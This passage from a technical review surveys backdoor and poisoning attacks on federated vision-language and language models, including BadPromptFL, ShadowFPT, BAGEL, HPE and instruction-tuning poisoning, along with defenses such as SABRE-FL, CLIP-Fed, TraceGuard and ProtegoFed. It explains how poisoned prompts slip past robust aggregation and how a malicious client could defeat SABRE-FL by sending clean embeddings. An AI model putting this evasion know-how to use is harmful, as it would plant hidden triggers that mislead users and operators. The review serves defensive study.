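| Plain averaging | 90.9 / 90.5 | 91.8 / 98.6 | 76.3 / 93.2 | 71.7 / 92.7 | 61.1 / 82.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 90.1 / 88.9 | 91.4 / 88.9 | 76.2 / 92.8 | 74.1 / 92.4 | 59.2 / 81.8 |
| Added noise | 88.7 / 66.3 | 65.1 / 70.0 | 28.3 / 80.0 | 63.3 / 67.6 | 42.1 / 14.0 |
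| FoolsGold | 85.6 / 77.8 | 62.7 / 61.9 | 32.1 / 0.4 | 64.8 / 1.7 | 40.5 / 1.8 |
| Multi-metric | 88.7 / 95.8 | 89.2 / 97.1 | 67.3 / 99.9 | 70.2 / 99.1 | 55.8 / 53.1 |

Multi-Krum hardly helps, probably because the poisoned prompts lie close to the honest ones. Where FoolsGold or added noise stops the backdoor, the prompt usually also loses most of the accuracy it gained from training. On EuroSAT, FoolsGold cut the attack's success rate to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 32.1%, below the 37.5% of an untrained prompt. As with robust learning rate on CIFAR-10, the low success rate is therefore weak evidence for the defense. FoolsGold penalizes clients that send similar updates, and honest clients' updates may well be similar because they all adjust the same few vectors of the same frozen model.

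The multi-metric defense is an exception. With ViT-B/16, it cut the attack success rate to 5.2% on Caltech101, 6.2% on EuroSAT and 2.1% on DTD, while keeping accuracy within about two points of plain averaging. With ResNet-50, the attack success rates under the same defense were 95.8%, 99.9% and 53.1% on those datasets. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and an operator could not rely on a defense whose effect depends so much on the encoder.

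Khan and colleagues' attack is easier to stop. The next table gives its success rates, in percent.

| Defense | Flowers | Pets | DTD | Aircraft | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 41.7 | 16.3 | 34.8 | 93.9 | 20.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 | 5.6 | 31.0 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| Median | 10.4 | 5.3 | 28.1 | 79.4 | 5.5 |
| Norm bounding | 22.0 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 86.2 | 17.2 |
| FLAME | 3.8 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 16.4 | 3.2 |

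None of these defenses lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. The median and the trimmed mean worked well on Flowers, Pets and Food101, but they barely helped on DTD and left attack success rates at about 80% on Aircraft. Norm bounding was the weakest, which suggests that the poisoned prompts did not have unusually large norms. FLAME did far better than the rest, although it had failed against a repeated fixed trigger in Dao and colleagues' image tests.

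Neither paper tests the other's attack, and they have no robust aggregation rule in common, so their results cannot show whether FLAME would also stop BadPromptFL. ShadowFPT gives reason to doubt that it would. The next table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over three datasets and three types of prompt: text, visual and both combined. The middle column shows the older attack that did best against each rule.

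| Aggregation rule | Strongest older attack | ShadowFPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.9 | 98.3 |
| Krum | 22.7 | 96.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 32.6 | 98.0 |
| FoolsGold | 40.0 | 96.9 |
| FLTrust | 33.3 | 98.3 |
| FLAME | 13.2 | 97.9 |

Robust aggregation still weakens attacks designed for other models when they are applied to prompts, but it has almost no effect on ShadowFPT. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the malicious prompt looking ordinary. In their plot of the clients' prompts, it lies almost at the center of the honest group, so a server that compares prompts would have no basis for rejecting it.

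None of the three attacks scales up the malicious prompt, as model replacement does. Khan and colleagues leave such model poisoning to future work.

### Looking for the backdoor after training

Other defenses examine the finished model or the images that users submit. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them against BadPromptFL.

STRIP blends each incoming image with several others and measures how much the predictions vary. An image with a robust trigger keeps its target label whatever is blended into it, so its predictions vary little. With BadPromptFL, the measurements for clean and triggered images largely overlapped. Zhang and colleagues write that the attackers craft the triggered images to imitate clean ones in this respect, but no part of the attackers' objective optimizes for this. A simpler explanation is that blending disrupts the trigger's faint noise along with everything else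 in the image.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably a backdoor's target. The method reports an anomaly index, and values above 2 are suspicious. For BadPromptFL, the index ranged from 1.08 to 1.71 on two datasets, even though the defender had 500 images. BadCLIP also evaded detection. Bai and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse assumes a trigger confined to a patch, whereas these triggers cover the whole image.

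The third method, channel Lipschitzness pruning, removes the parts of a network that react most strongly to small changes in the input. Light pruning left both clean accuracy and the backdoor intact, and heavy pruning destroyed both. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern with BadCLIP. The attackers trained only the prompt and left CLIP's neurons unchanged, so pruning damages an unmodified encoder by removing its ordinary sensitivity to noise, and a loss of accuracy is expected. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that the neurons behind normal and malicious behavior are entangled.

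### Would the trigger fool a clean prompt?

A high attack success rate does not prove that the poisoning worked. In the cat and dog example, the trigger could have changed the similarities to 0.26 and 0.29 without any poisoning of the prompt. The same doubt arose with optimized image triggers and with the forecasting attack TDBA. It is stronger with prompts because the attacker can download the frozen encoder and optimize a trigger against it.

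Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, shows that a single pattern can mislead CLIP on many images. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024), one patch cut the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 77.9% to 12.2%. The noise pattern in *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) misled one version of CLIP about 95% of the time in matching images with captions. Both attacks succeed if CLIP gives any wrong answer, which is easier than making it give the particular answer a backdoor requires.

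The obvious control is to train a prompt without attackers, optimize a trigger against it, and measure how often triggered images are classified as the target class. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues report this. Zhang and colleagues write that the untrained prompt had a success rate of zero, but their tables have dashes in place of those figures. Khan and colleagues give only clean accuracy for training without an attack.

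Khan and colleagues' other results suggest that their triggers do need a poisoned prompt. Attack success rose with the share of malicious clients, and median aggregation cut it by three-quarters on Flowers. On Aircraft, it fell from 93.9% to 7.6% when the server used the paper's own defense, which tries to detect and exclude poisoned clients. Excluding those clients would have made little difference if the triggers had worked on any prompt. But each attacker had fitted its trigger to its own poisoned prompt, which the server then rejected, so a trigger fitted to the clean shared prompt might have done better.

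The evidence from BadPromptFL is mixed. With added noise, the EuroSAT prompt was less accurate than an untrained one, yet the trigger still worked 80% of the time. That could mean the trigger works on almost any prompt, or that the noise erased the useful training but left the backdoor intact. With FoolsGold, accuracy on EuroSAT was similarly low but the trigger almost never worked, so the trigger does not work on every nearly useless prompt.

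Zhai and colleagues came closest to running the control when they tested the prepared patch on Caltech101 with prompts that the malicious client had not poisoned. The table gives success rates for text prompts, in percent.

| Version | Average over nine aggregation rules | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared patch, no poisoning | 49.8 | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| Full attack | 90.4 | 84.7 | 92.5 |

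So the patch alone achieved more than half of the full attack's average success rate. A version that started from a random patch, apparently with poisoning, reached only 21.3%, which suggests that preparing the trigger contributed more on this dataset than poisoning the prompt did.

Even so, the comparison seems to change two things at once. The full attack poisons the prompt and keeps adapting the patch to the current shared prompt, while the version without poisoning seems to do neither. Without a test that combines an adapted patch with a clean prompt, some of the rise from 49.8% to 90.4% may come from a better patch. The same problem affects the result for Krum, which adopts a single client's prompt in each round. Either Krum often chose the one malicious prompt among the 20, or much of the increase from 25.2% to 84.7% came from adapting the patch.

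The trigger and the prompt can also each cause part of the misclassification. Suppose a trigger alone brings the similarities with "cat" and "dog" to 0.27 each, so the model gives both the same probability. If a poisoned prompt then raises the similarity with "dog" by just 0.02, the probability of "dog" rises to 88%. A prompt that looks entirely normal could cause a change this small, which would explain how poisoning can add a lot to the success rate without giving the server anything to detect.

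The choice of defense depends on how well the trigger works without a poisoned prompt. If the attack needs a poisoned prompt, a server can stop it by finding and excluding the malicious clients. Excluding them would not help if the trigger also works on a clean prompt, because every client receives the shared prompt. A client that never sent a poisoned update could still optimize a trigger against the final version and use it.

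## Detecting poisoned clients through embeddings

A poisoned prompt can look like any other, but the trigger still has to shift the image's embedding, even when the noise is too faint for a person to see. Khan and colleagues paired their attack on federated prompts with a defense based on this shift. They reasoned that if the shift is large enough to fool one classifier, a second classifier may be able to detect it.

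### How SABRE-FL works

In SABRE-FL, a defense by Khan and colleagues, the server trains a detector on public images before federated training begins. The researchers took images from Caltech-101, added triggers to some of them with their own attack method, and passed both clean and triggered images through CLIP's encoder. They then trained a small neural network to output 1 for the embeddings of triggered images and 0 for those of clean images.

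In each round, every client sends the embeddings of its training images along with its prompt. If a client sends $n$ embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and $D$ is the detector, the client's score is

$$S = \frac{D(z_1) + \dots + D(z_n)}{n}$$

The server discards the prompts of the $m$ most suspicious clients and averages the rest. Because it scores whole clients, it can still identify attackers when the detector misclassifies some images. For example, if the detector flags 95% of triggered images and 5% of clean ones, it will flag about 41 images from an attacker with triggers on 40 of its 100 images, and about five from an honest client with 100 images.

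SABRE-FL relies on the formal assumption that adding the trigger to an image always moves its embedding by more than some minimum distance, $\lVert z - z^* \rVert > \epsilon$, where $z$ is the clean image's embedding and $z^*$ the triggered image's. This is not quite enough for detection, because the detector receives $z^*$ without $z$ to compare it with, and embeddings of two clean photos of different things also lie far apart. The trigger must also move embeddings to places where clean ones rarely lie, and whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

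The detector classified more than 90% of embeddings correctly on five datasets that it was not trained on. The attacker's target is the first class in each dataset, so it varies between datasets, and the detector must have learned something more general than closeness to one caption.

### Results on five datasets

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first two columns come from the main comparison, which apparently used eight clients, two of them malicious.

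| Dataset | FLAME | SABRE-FL | SABRE-FL, 32 clients | SABRE-FL, detector trained on Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 3.8 | 1.1 | 8.5 | – |
| Pets | 7.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| DTD | 8.7 | 6.8 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Aircraft | 16.4 | 7.6 | 24.7 | 0.2 |
| Food101 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Attacks had the lowest success rate against SABRE-FL on every dataset, and the defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The success rate was about one point lower than with the median or the trimmed mean on Pets, and more than 70 points lower on Aircraft. Some of the remaining success is probably not due to a backdoor, since a classifier that guessed at random among the 37 breeds in Pets would pick the target 2.7% of the time.

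SABRE-FL's lead over FLAME is less certain. It is under four points on four datasets and 8.8 points on Aircraft, where SABRE-FL's own results vary by more than that. The attack's success rate on Aircraft was 0.4% when the server removed both attackers and one honest client, but 17.2% when it removed both attackers and two honest clients. Khan and colleagues did not test FLAME with 32 clients, where SABRE-FL did worse.

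### When the server removes the wrong clients

The server has to choose $m$ in advance. Khan and colleagues note that other defenses, such as the trimmed mean, have the same requirement, and in their appendices they test what happens when $m$ is wrong. Removing one or two honest clients along with the attackers hardly changed clean accuracy. Failing to remove attackers did more harm. On DTD, the attack success rate rose from 11.3% with one missed attacker to 25.5% with four, and on Pets from 4.7% to 10.1%.

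Clean accuracy and attack success with two missed attackers are identical to those in the 32-client test. If a quarter of those 32 clients were malicious, as in the main tests, the detector may have caught only six of the eight. That would explain the higher success rates in the larger federation.

Random client selection makes $m$ harder to choose. If 25 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, a round contains 2.5 attackers on average, but some rounds have none and others have five or more, so a fixed $m$ is too high in some rounds and too low in others.

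Uneven data caused the worst failures. The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, without a defense and with SABRE-FL. A lower Dirichlet parameter means the classes are spread less evenly across clients.

| Dirichlet parameter | Aircraft | Food101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.7 → 0.1 | 36.0 → 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.0 → 33.0 | 14.7 → 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 85.7 → 4.4 | 36.1 → 33.2 |
| 0.3 | 86.7 → 83.9 | 71.6 → 19.9 |
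| 0.1 | 81.3 → 89.6 | 56.7 → 37.3 |

Khan and colleagues present these results as further support for SABRE-FL, but on Aircraft the defense stopped working at the two most uneven settings. At the last one, the attack did better with the defense than without it. This could happen if the server removed honest clients, which would give the attackers a larger share of the average.

The removal rule may be the cause. Khan and colleagues define a client's score as the share of its embeddings that the detector flags, but they describe the server as removing the clients with the most flagged embeddings. The two rules agree when all clients hold the same number of images. But suppose an honest client has 400 images, of which the detector wrongly flags 20, and an attacker has 30, of which it flags 15. Ranking by number would put the honest client first for removal, even though the detector flagged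 only 5% of its images and 50% of the attacker's. A Dirichlet split usually produces clients of different sizes, so ranking them by share might repair some of the damage. It would not help if the detector tends to flag certain classes even in honest clients' data and one honest client holds most of the images in those classes.

### Triggers the detector was not trained on

Khan and colleagues trained the detector on triggers made by the same method that the attackers use. In their appendices, they vary the strength of the noise and the time spent optimizing it. With noise at half the usual strength, SABRE-FL cut the attack's success rate from 80.0% to 1.0% on Aircraft and from 27.8% to 5.8% on DTD. It also worked against double-strength noise and longer optimization. Together with the results from the detector trained on Flowers, these tests show that the method does not depend on one dataset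 or one noise level, but every trigger in them is faint noise over the whole image.

Zhai and colleagues instead use a small patch in the corner, and they mention SABRE-FL but don't test their attack against it. Their optimization gives some reason to doubt that SABRE-FL would detect the attack. On Caltech101, a patch fitted only to the target's caption had an average success rate of 66.4%. Imitating the encoder's intermediate outputs for real images of the target class raised that to 90.4%. Making triggered images resemble real ones inside the encoder may therefore make the attack more effective as well as harder to detect.

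Natural triggers could be even harder to detect. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes SABLE, an attack on federated image classifiers with triggers that fit the picture's content. It kept high success rates under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME. A photo with such a trigger can be an ordinary photo with an ordinary embedding, like the photos of green cars in the early backdoor experiments, so a detector trained on noise would be unlikely to flag it. Nobody has tested SABLE on shared prompts, where the attacker cannot retrain the encoder to respond to the trigger.

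### Can the server trust the embeddings?

A malicious client can defeat SABRE-FL by training its prompt on triggered images but sending the embeddings of clean ones, because the method does not check that the embeddings come from the images used to train the prompt. The server has no labels, so it cannot measure the prompt's accuracy on those embeddings, and a backdoored prompt would classify clean images well anyway.

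This evasion requires no new ability, because Khan and colleagues already assume that the attacker controls the device and optimizes a trigger on it. Yet the defense relies on that attacker to report the embeddings of its poisoned images truthfully. None of their experiments, in the main text or the appendices, includes a client that lies about its embeddings. SABRE-FL therefore protects mainly against poisoned data on a device whose software still follows the protocol, for example when someone has slipped triggered photos into an honest client's collection.

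### What embeddings reveal

With SABRE-FL, clients send a 512-number embedding of each image in addition to the prompt, so the embeddings for 100 images are 25 times as large as the prompt. Each client's embeddings must also be identifiable to the server, so secure aggregation cannot be used to hide individual contributions.

Khan and colleagues argue that the privacy risk is small because CLIP's embeddings are compressed, the encoder never trains on client data, and its training did not reward keeping the details needed to reconstruct an image. They still call the design a trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

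Later work weakens this argument. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered image content from single embeddings produced by CLIP and three other models. They assumed the attacker has no access to the encoder, so it first learns a matrix that maps the stolen embeddings into the space of a model it does have. It then finds short descriptive tags close to each embedding, has a language model turn them into a caption, and uses an image generator to draw a rough picture. From the rough pictures alone, vision-language models identified nearly half of the objects they found in the originals. Descriptions of the overall scene scored about 0.75 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A server running SABRE-FL would have an easier task, because it already has the encoder and can skip the mapping.

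In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used CLIP features to reconstruct images that showed people's apparent age, skin tone, facial expression and surroundings. They used the full sequence of vectors that CLIP computes for the parts of an image, which holds more detail than the single vector a SABRE-FL client sends. Their results point to a privacy risk in CLIP features generally, but they don't measure how much SABRE-FL leaks.

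They also propose a remedy, a small network that alters the features before anyone else receives them. Its training rewards good classification and penalizes faithful reconstruction. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected level, while reconstructions became much less faithful. A federation could try altering embeddings in a similar way before sending them, but it would have to retrain the detector, and the alteration might erase the trace of a faint trigger. The altered embeddings would also still reveal general content, by design. A hospital's embeddings might no longer reveal a patient's face but could still reveal that an image shows a patient in a hospital bed.

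Clients could avoid sending embeddings by checking the models themselves. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) describes two such defenses, FLShield and CrowdGuard, in which clients test candidate models on their own data and vote on which look malicious. But malicious clients can vote too, and honest clients usually have no images containing the trigger to test with.

### CLIP as the defender

Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed CLIP-Fed, which uses CLIP to clean an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-18, that clients train in full. CLIP is not the model under attack, so the method's success doesn't show whether a federation that adapts CLIP itself is safe.

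The server never receives client images or embeddings. It uses a generative model to make its own dataset of images showing each class in varied scenes, such as a frog partly hidden by leaves. It then adds noise in the range of spatial frequencies that visible triggers disturb most, so the images stand in for triggered ones but keep their correct labels.

In each round, the server clusters the clients' models and averages those in the main cluster, much as FLAME does. It then retrains the shared model on its own images. For an image of class $c$ with feature vector $v$, one part of the training minimizes

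$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq c} \exp(\text{sim}(v, e_k)/\tau)}$$

where $e_c$ is CLIP's embedding of the class name and the $e_k$ are its embeddings of the other names. This pulls noisy frogs toward "frog" and away from whatever class an attacker has chosen. A similar term uses CLIP's image embeddings. Finally, the server trains the shared model to give the same class probabilities as CLIP.

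The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have few images.

| Test | Plain averaging | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 78.9 / 96.1 | 70.8 / 3.6 | 81.5 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, split trigger | 78.2 / 91.7 | 72.8 / 4.2 | 81.8 / 1.9 |
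| CIFAR-100, fixed trigger | 43.1 / 97.1 | 45.1 / 38.0 | 45.5 / 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, fixed trigger, 40% malicious | 68.0 / 97.6 | 66.5 / 10.6 | 72.2 / 4.9 |

On CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed improved on FLAME mostly in accuracy, because FLAME had already stopped nearly all of the attack. In Dao and colleagues' stricter test on the same dataset, a fixed trigger succeeded 84% of the time against FLAME, so the attacks in CLIP-Fed's test were probably easy to stop. The gains on CIFAR-100 and with 40% malicious clients are better evidence that cleaning the model helps beyond clustering alone. CLIP-Fed also kept the attack success rate below 3% at all three levels of heterogeneity that Gai and colleagues tested, which fits their argument that cleaning after aggregation does not depend on how similar the clients are.

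CLIP-Fed is more accurate than the undefended model, which suggests that the classifier also learns things from CLIP that it did not learn from the clients' data. Both cleaning steps lowered the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, the rate was 2.6% with both steps, 6.3% without the feature training and 7.4% without matching CLIP's probabilities. Gai and colleagues kept the clustering in every version, so it is unclear how well the cleaning would work alone.

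The method needs a pretrained model that already recognizes the classes, as CLIP does for frogs and airplanes. CLIP cannot label a stretch of wristband acceleration data or supply the correct forecast for a base station. The method is also poorly suited to federated prompt learning when the teacher and the victim use the same frozen encoder, because a trigger optimized against that encoder can mislead both. The server would then need a different model as the teacher.

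### Filters built for central training

Other defenses remove poisoned examples before training. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for large collections of image-text pairs. Its premise is that a small set of poisoned pairs must push the model in a common direction to have any effect, and that this leaves patterns across the collection even when each pair looks plausible.

One of its six features finds the ten images most similar to a given image and measures how well their captions match that image's own caption:

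$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $N(i)$ contains the ten neighbors and $y$ is a caption's embedding. If an attacker captions a photo of a dog as a banana, the photo's neighbors will mostly have captions about dogs, and the score will be low. Another feature measures how common an example's most frequent phrase is in the collection, and a third measures whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its neighbors better.

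A clean example can have an extreme value on any one feature, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. It uses the agreement among rankings to set how many examples to remove, so the defender doesn't need to know the share of poisons in advance, whereas SABRE-FL's server does.

In 19 centralized tests, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples, and the attack's success measure fell to 1% or less in 13 of them. Against ToxicTextCLIP, however, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time even though TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons. Li and colleagues also report that TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++ at every poisoning rate they tested below 5% and discarded 5–20% of collections that contained no poison. In one test, an attacker who knew the method and alternated between two phrasings reduced the share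 of poisons it caught to 13%.

Federated learning would spread the patterns that TraceGuard looks for across clients. A client with a few hundred images has few close neighbors for each, and in prompt learning the text is often just a class name, which provides little information for phrase features. If a supplier had poisoned half of one client's data, the attacker's phrase would be common there, and TraceGuard treats phrases that are common throughout a collection as ordinary. These are inferences from the design, since Li and colleagues did not test it in a federation.

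Filters for text face the same obstacle. *ProtegoFed* (2026) compares its defense for federated training of language models with filters made for centralized training, because no filter for individual examples existed for federated learning. One of them, ONION, reduced accuracy on a question-answering dataset from 46% to 10%.

Which check is possible depends on who holds the data it needs:

| Check | What it needs | Who can run it |
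|---|---|---|
| SABRE-FL | Embeddings of every client's images | The server, if clients send them honestly |
| SABRE-FL's detector alone | The images to be checked | Any client, on its own data |
| CLIP-Fed | Clients' models, class names and generated images | The server |
| TraceGuard | A whole collection of image-text pairs | A client, on its own share only |
| Neural Cleanse | The shared model and a set of clean images | A client; the server lacks the images, as Zhang and colleagues point out |

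As with TimeGuard and SafeTime, local filtering helps only honest clients whose data someone else has poisoned.

An operator could also run SABRE-FL's detector on the images that users submit to the finished model. Clients would not have to share embeddings during training, and the detector could catch triggers that work on a clean prompt. But the operator would have to judge each image separately, without a client's other images to average out mistakes. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every image with a trigger.

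## Poisoning shared encoders and generative vision-language models

SABRE-FL's detector relies on CLIP's encoder staying frozen, which makes clean embeddings predictable in advance. Some federations train the encoder itself, which lets a malicious client change how the model represents images. Others fine-tune a model that generates text, and an attacker can try to make it output any sentence.

### Training an encoder by contrast

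In federated contrastive learning, clients train a shared encoder on unlabeled images. Each client makes two altered versions of every image, for instance by cropping it in different ways. It then trains the encoder to place the two versions close together and away from other images. If $z$ and $z^+$ are the embeddings of the two versions, the client minimizes

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(z, z_j)/\tau)}$$

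where the $z_j$ are the embeddings of other images. Suppose the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5 and there are two other images. If all three similarities are 0.5, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10. If the matching pair rises to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.34.

The trained encoder outputs only embeddings. Users train a small classifier on these embeddings with a few labeled examples from their own task, so one encoder can serve many tasks.

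An attacker in such a federation has no labels to flip and may not know what the encoder will be used for. The attacker can still choose where the encoder places triggered images among its embeddings. If it places every triggered image next to a photo of a truck, any classifier built on the encoder that recognizes trucks will label those images "truck". The attack has no predictable effect on a task without trucks.

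### A backdoor that classifiers inherit

*BadEncoder* (2021) introduced this kind of attack for a single pretrained image encoder, without federated learning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BAGEL*, extended it to federations. Each attacker collects a reference image $a$ of the class it wants and trains its copy of the encoder, $f$, to minimize

$$L = -\,\text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta), f(a)\big) - \text{sim}\big(f(a), f_t(a)\big) - \text{sim}\big(f(x), f_t(x)\big)$$

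averaged over its images $x$. Here $\delta$ is the trigger and $f_t$ is the current shared encoder. The first term pulls triggered images toward the reference. The other two keep the reference and all clean images where the shared encoder already puts them, so that the encoder stays useful.

The clients trained on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabeled photos. Each round included three attackers and seven honest clients. The attackers either all pursued the same three targets or had one target each, depending on the version of the attack. Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier for each of three tasks on top of the frozen encoder. The table gives attack success rates in percent, including those for an encoder trained without attackers.

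| Task and target class | No attackers | Same targets, even data | Separate targets, even data | Same targets, uneven data | Separate targets, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, "one" | 30.9 | 78.5 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10, "truck" | 11.6 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| Traffic signs, "yield" | 18.0 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |

The first column is a control, which was missing for two of the three attacks on federated prompts. Poisoning accounts for most of the success on trucks and yield signs but a smaller part on house numbers, where almost a third of triggered images were classified as "one" even without poisoning. Clean accuracy also fell by about four points on house numbers but barely changed on the other two tasks with even data.

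The attackers had a strong position in these tests because they made up 30% of the participants and took part in every attack round. Huang and colleagues note that the shared model otherwise forgets the backdoor quickly. The attackers' success also depended on their training data. When honest clients trained on CIFAR-10 and the attackers with shared targets trained on animal photos, success on the truck task was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when those attackers used a large and varied set of images.

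*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) lists BAGEL as an attack tested without defenses, but Huang and colleagues tested two defenses against it. FoolsGold kept the success rate low when attackers shared the same targets, because their updates resembled one another. When attackers had separate targets, the rate rose slowly at first and then became high. Clipping updates and adding noise stopped attackers who sent a single update scaled up by a factor of 100, but not those who sent unscaled updates round after round. Norm bounding showed the same pattern with image classifiers in *BackFed*, so this weakness carries over to encoders.

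A newer attack needs fewer malicious clients. *HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used five clients, one of them malicious, and a poisoning rate of 1%. The backdoor succeeded more than 91% of the time in every main test. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and used on STL-10, the success rate was 99.4%, compared with 10.7% for a clean encoder, and it was still 96.1% after 100 rounds without the attacker. To make the backdoor last, the attacker changes parameters that honest clients rarely alter, as Neurotoxin does. Neurotoxin failed on prompts, which have few parameters compared with the millions in an encoder.

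Wang and colleagues also report high success rates under Krum, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME and two defenses that examine what the clients' models have learned. One of those, EmInspector, was designed for this kind of federation and looks for backdoors in the embeddings from clients' encoders. Beatrix, a separate check for triggered images, flags images with unusual embeddings. It clearly separated images poisoned by BadEncoder from clean ones, but the two groups partly overlapped under HPE. Detection through embeddings is therefore harder when the attacker helps train the encoder.

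Both studies used only image encoders. Huang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen when they built the classifiers and leave open whether the backdoor would survive if users retrained the encoder for their own task. There is even less evidence on other kinds of data. Kuniyilh and Machacy write that there is no solid work on backdoor attacks against contrastive models for sensor data, although such models already process readings from wearable devices.

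### What LoRA lets an attacker change

A generative vision-language model, such as LLaVA, takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In federated instruction tuning, clients adapt such a model by training it on example questions and answers. They usually send only the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, whose product the model adds to its frozen weights.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves like the pretrained one. As training updates the matrices, $BA$ can change how a layer responds to any input. An attacker can therefore train the model to respond to an ordinary word or object that previously had no special effect, whereas a poisoned prompt for CLIP could change only the caption embeddings.

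Because generative vision-language models output free text, an attacker also has more possible goals. The attacker can make the model add a chosen sentence, such as an invitation to click on a malicious link, whenever a trigger appears in the question, or try to make it repeat private text from other clients' training data. Researchers have tested both attacks in federated learning.

### Poison spread over honest clients

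Most defenses assume that a few clients are malicious and the rest have clean data. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a federation in which every client is honest but some of their data is poisoned. Companies often train language models on users' conversations or on material from public platforms, and an attacker can plant examples there without joining the federation.

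The experiments used ten clients, two seven-billion-parameter language models and two sets of trivia questions. The trigger was either the common word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "tq". The attack succeeded 93–99.5% of the time with 10% of every client's data poisoned, and more than 70% of the time with only 2% poisoned. It worked even though the LoRA matrices had an inner dimension of just four, so a small update does not protect against a backdoor.

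The attack works because the poison shifts every client's update in the same direction. Suppose five clients with clean data would send updates of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for some parameter, and poisoned examples add 0.3 to each. The server receives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean, median and trimmed mean are all 0.3, so each cancels the differences between clients but keeps the full shift caused by the poison. No update stands out as one to remove.

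Zhao and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the combined update's strength in the backdoor's direction to its strength in all other directions. They estimated the backdoor's direction by subtracting the average update of clean clients from that of affected clients. The ratio rose quickly in early rounds, then fell as the model finished learning the backdoor. It cannot serve as a defense, because computing it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data. It also cannot be computed when all clients are affected, as in their main experiment.

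The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that existing defenses are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. When fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed, which clusters updates by their low-frequency components, kept the attack's success rate close to zero. Both assume that most clients are clean, so they failed once affected clients became the majority, and this assumption can break whether or not the clients intend harm. Under FoundationFL, which adds copies of an update to the pool, the success rate rose at every stage.

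Concentrated poison was also less effective even without a defense. When only one client in ten had poisoned data, at a rate of 10%, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. A malicious client could do far better by scaling its update or training longer on the poison, which honest clients don't do.

### Cleaning the data at the clients

Several of the same researchers developed *ProtegoFed*, in which clients search their data for poisoned examples once, before training begins. The method assumes that a backdoor detectably changes the gradient of each poisoned example, the direction in which that example would change the model. Poisoned examples link many questions to a single answer, a simpler pattern than the links between many questions and many answers in clean examples. The model learns this pattern faster, and it shows up mostly in the low frequencies of the gradient.

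The procedure has three steps:

1. Each client computes a gradient for every example, converts it to frequencies and clusters the results. It sends the server the average of its largest cluster.
2. The server clusters these averages and takes the mean of the largest group, $c_g$, as its picture of clean data. This step should exclude clients whose largest cluster was poison.
3. Each client adds $c_g$ to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps only the cluster that contains $c_g$.

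The gradients come from the $B$ matrix in the model's last layer. Clustering the gradients of $A$ from the same layer found only 37% of the poisoned examples, and more than 90% of the examples it flagged were clean, about what random flagging would give. The researchers attribute this to the random numbers in $A$. A simpler explanation is that $B$ is still zero before training. The gradient for $A$ is $B^{\top}G$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, so it is zero for every example and clustering cannot separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

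The main tests used 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for some of the question-answering datasets and triggers. GraCeFul is an earlier filter that also clusters gradients by frequency. It was designed for centralized training, so in these tests each client ran it separately.

| Dataset and trigger | No defense | Krum | Median | FreqFed | FoundationFL | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
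|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, rare strings | 98.1 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.2 | 89.7 | 79.7 | 0 |
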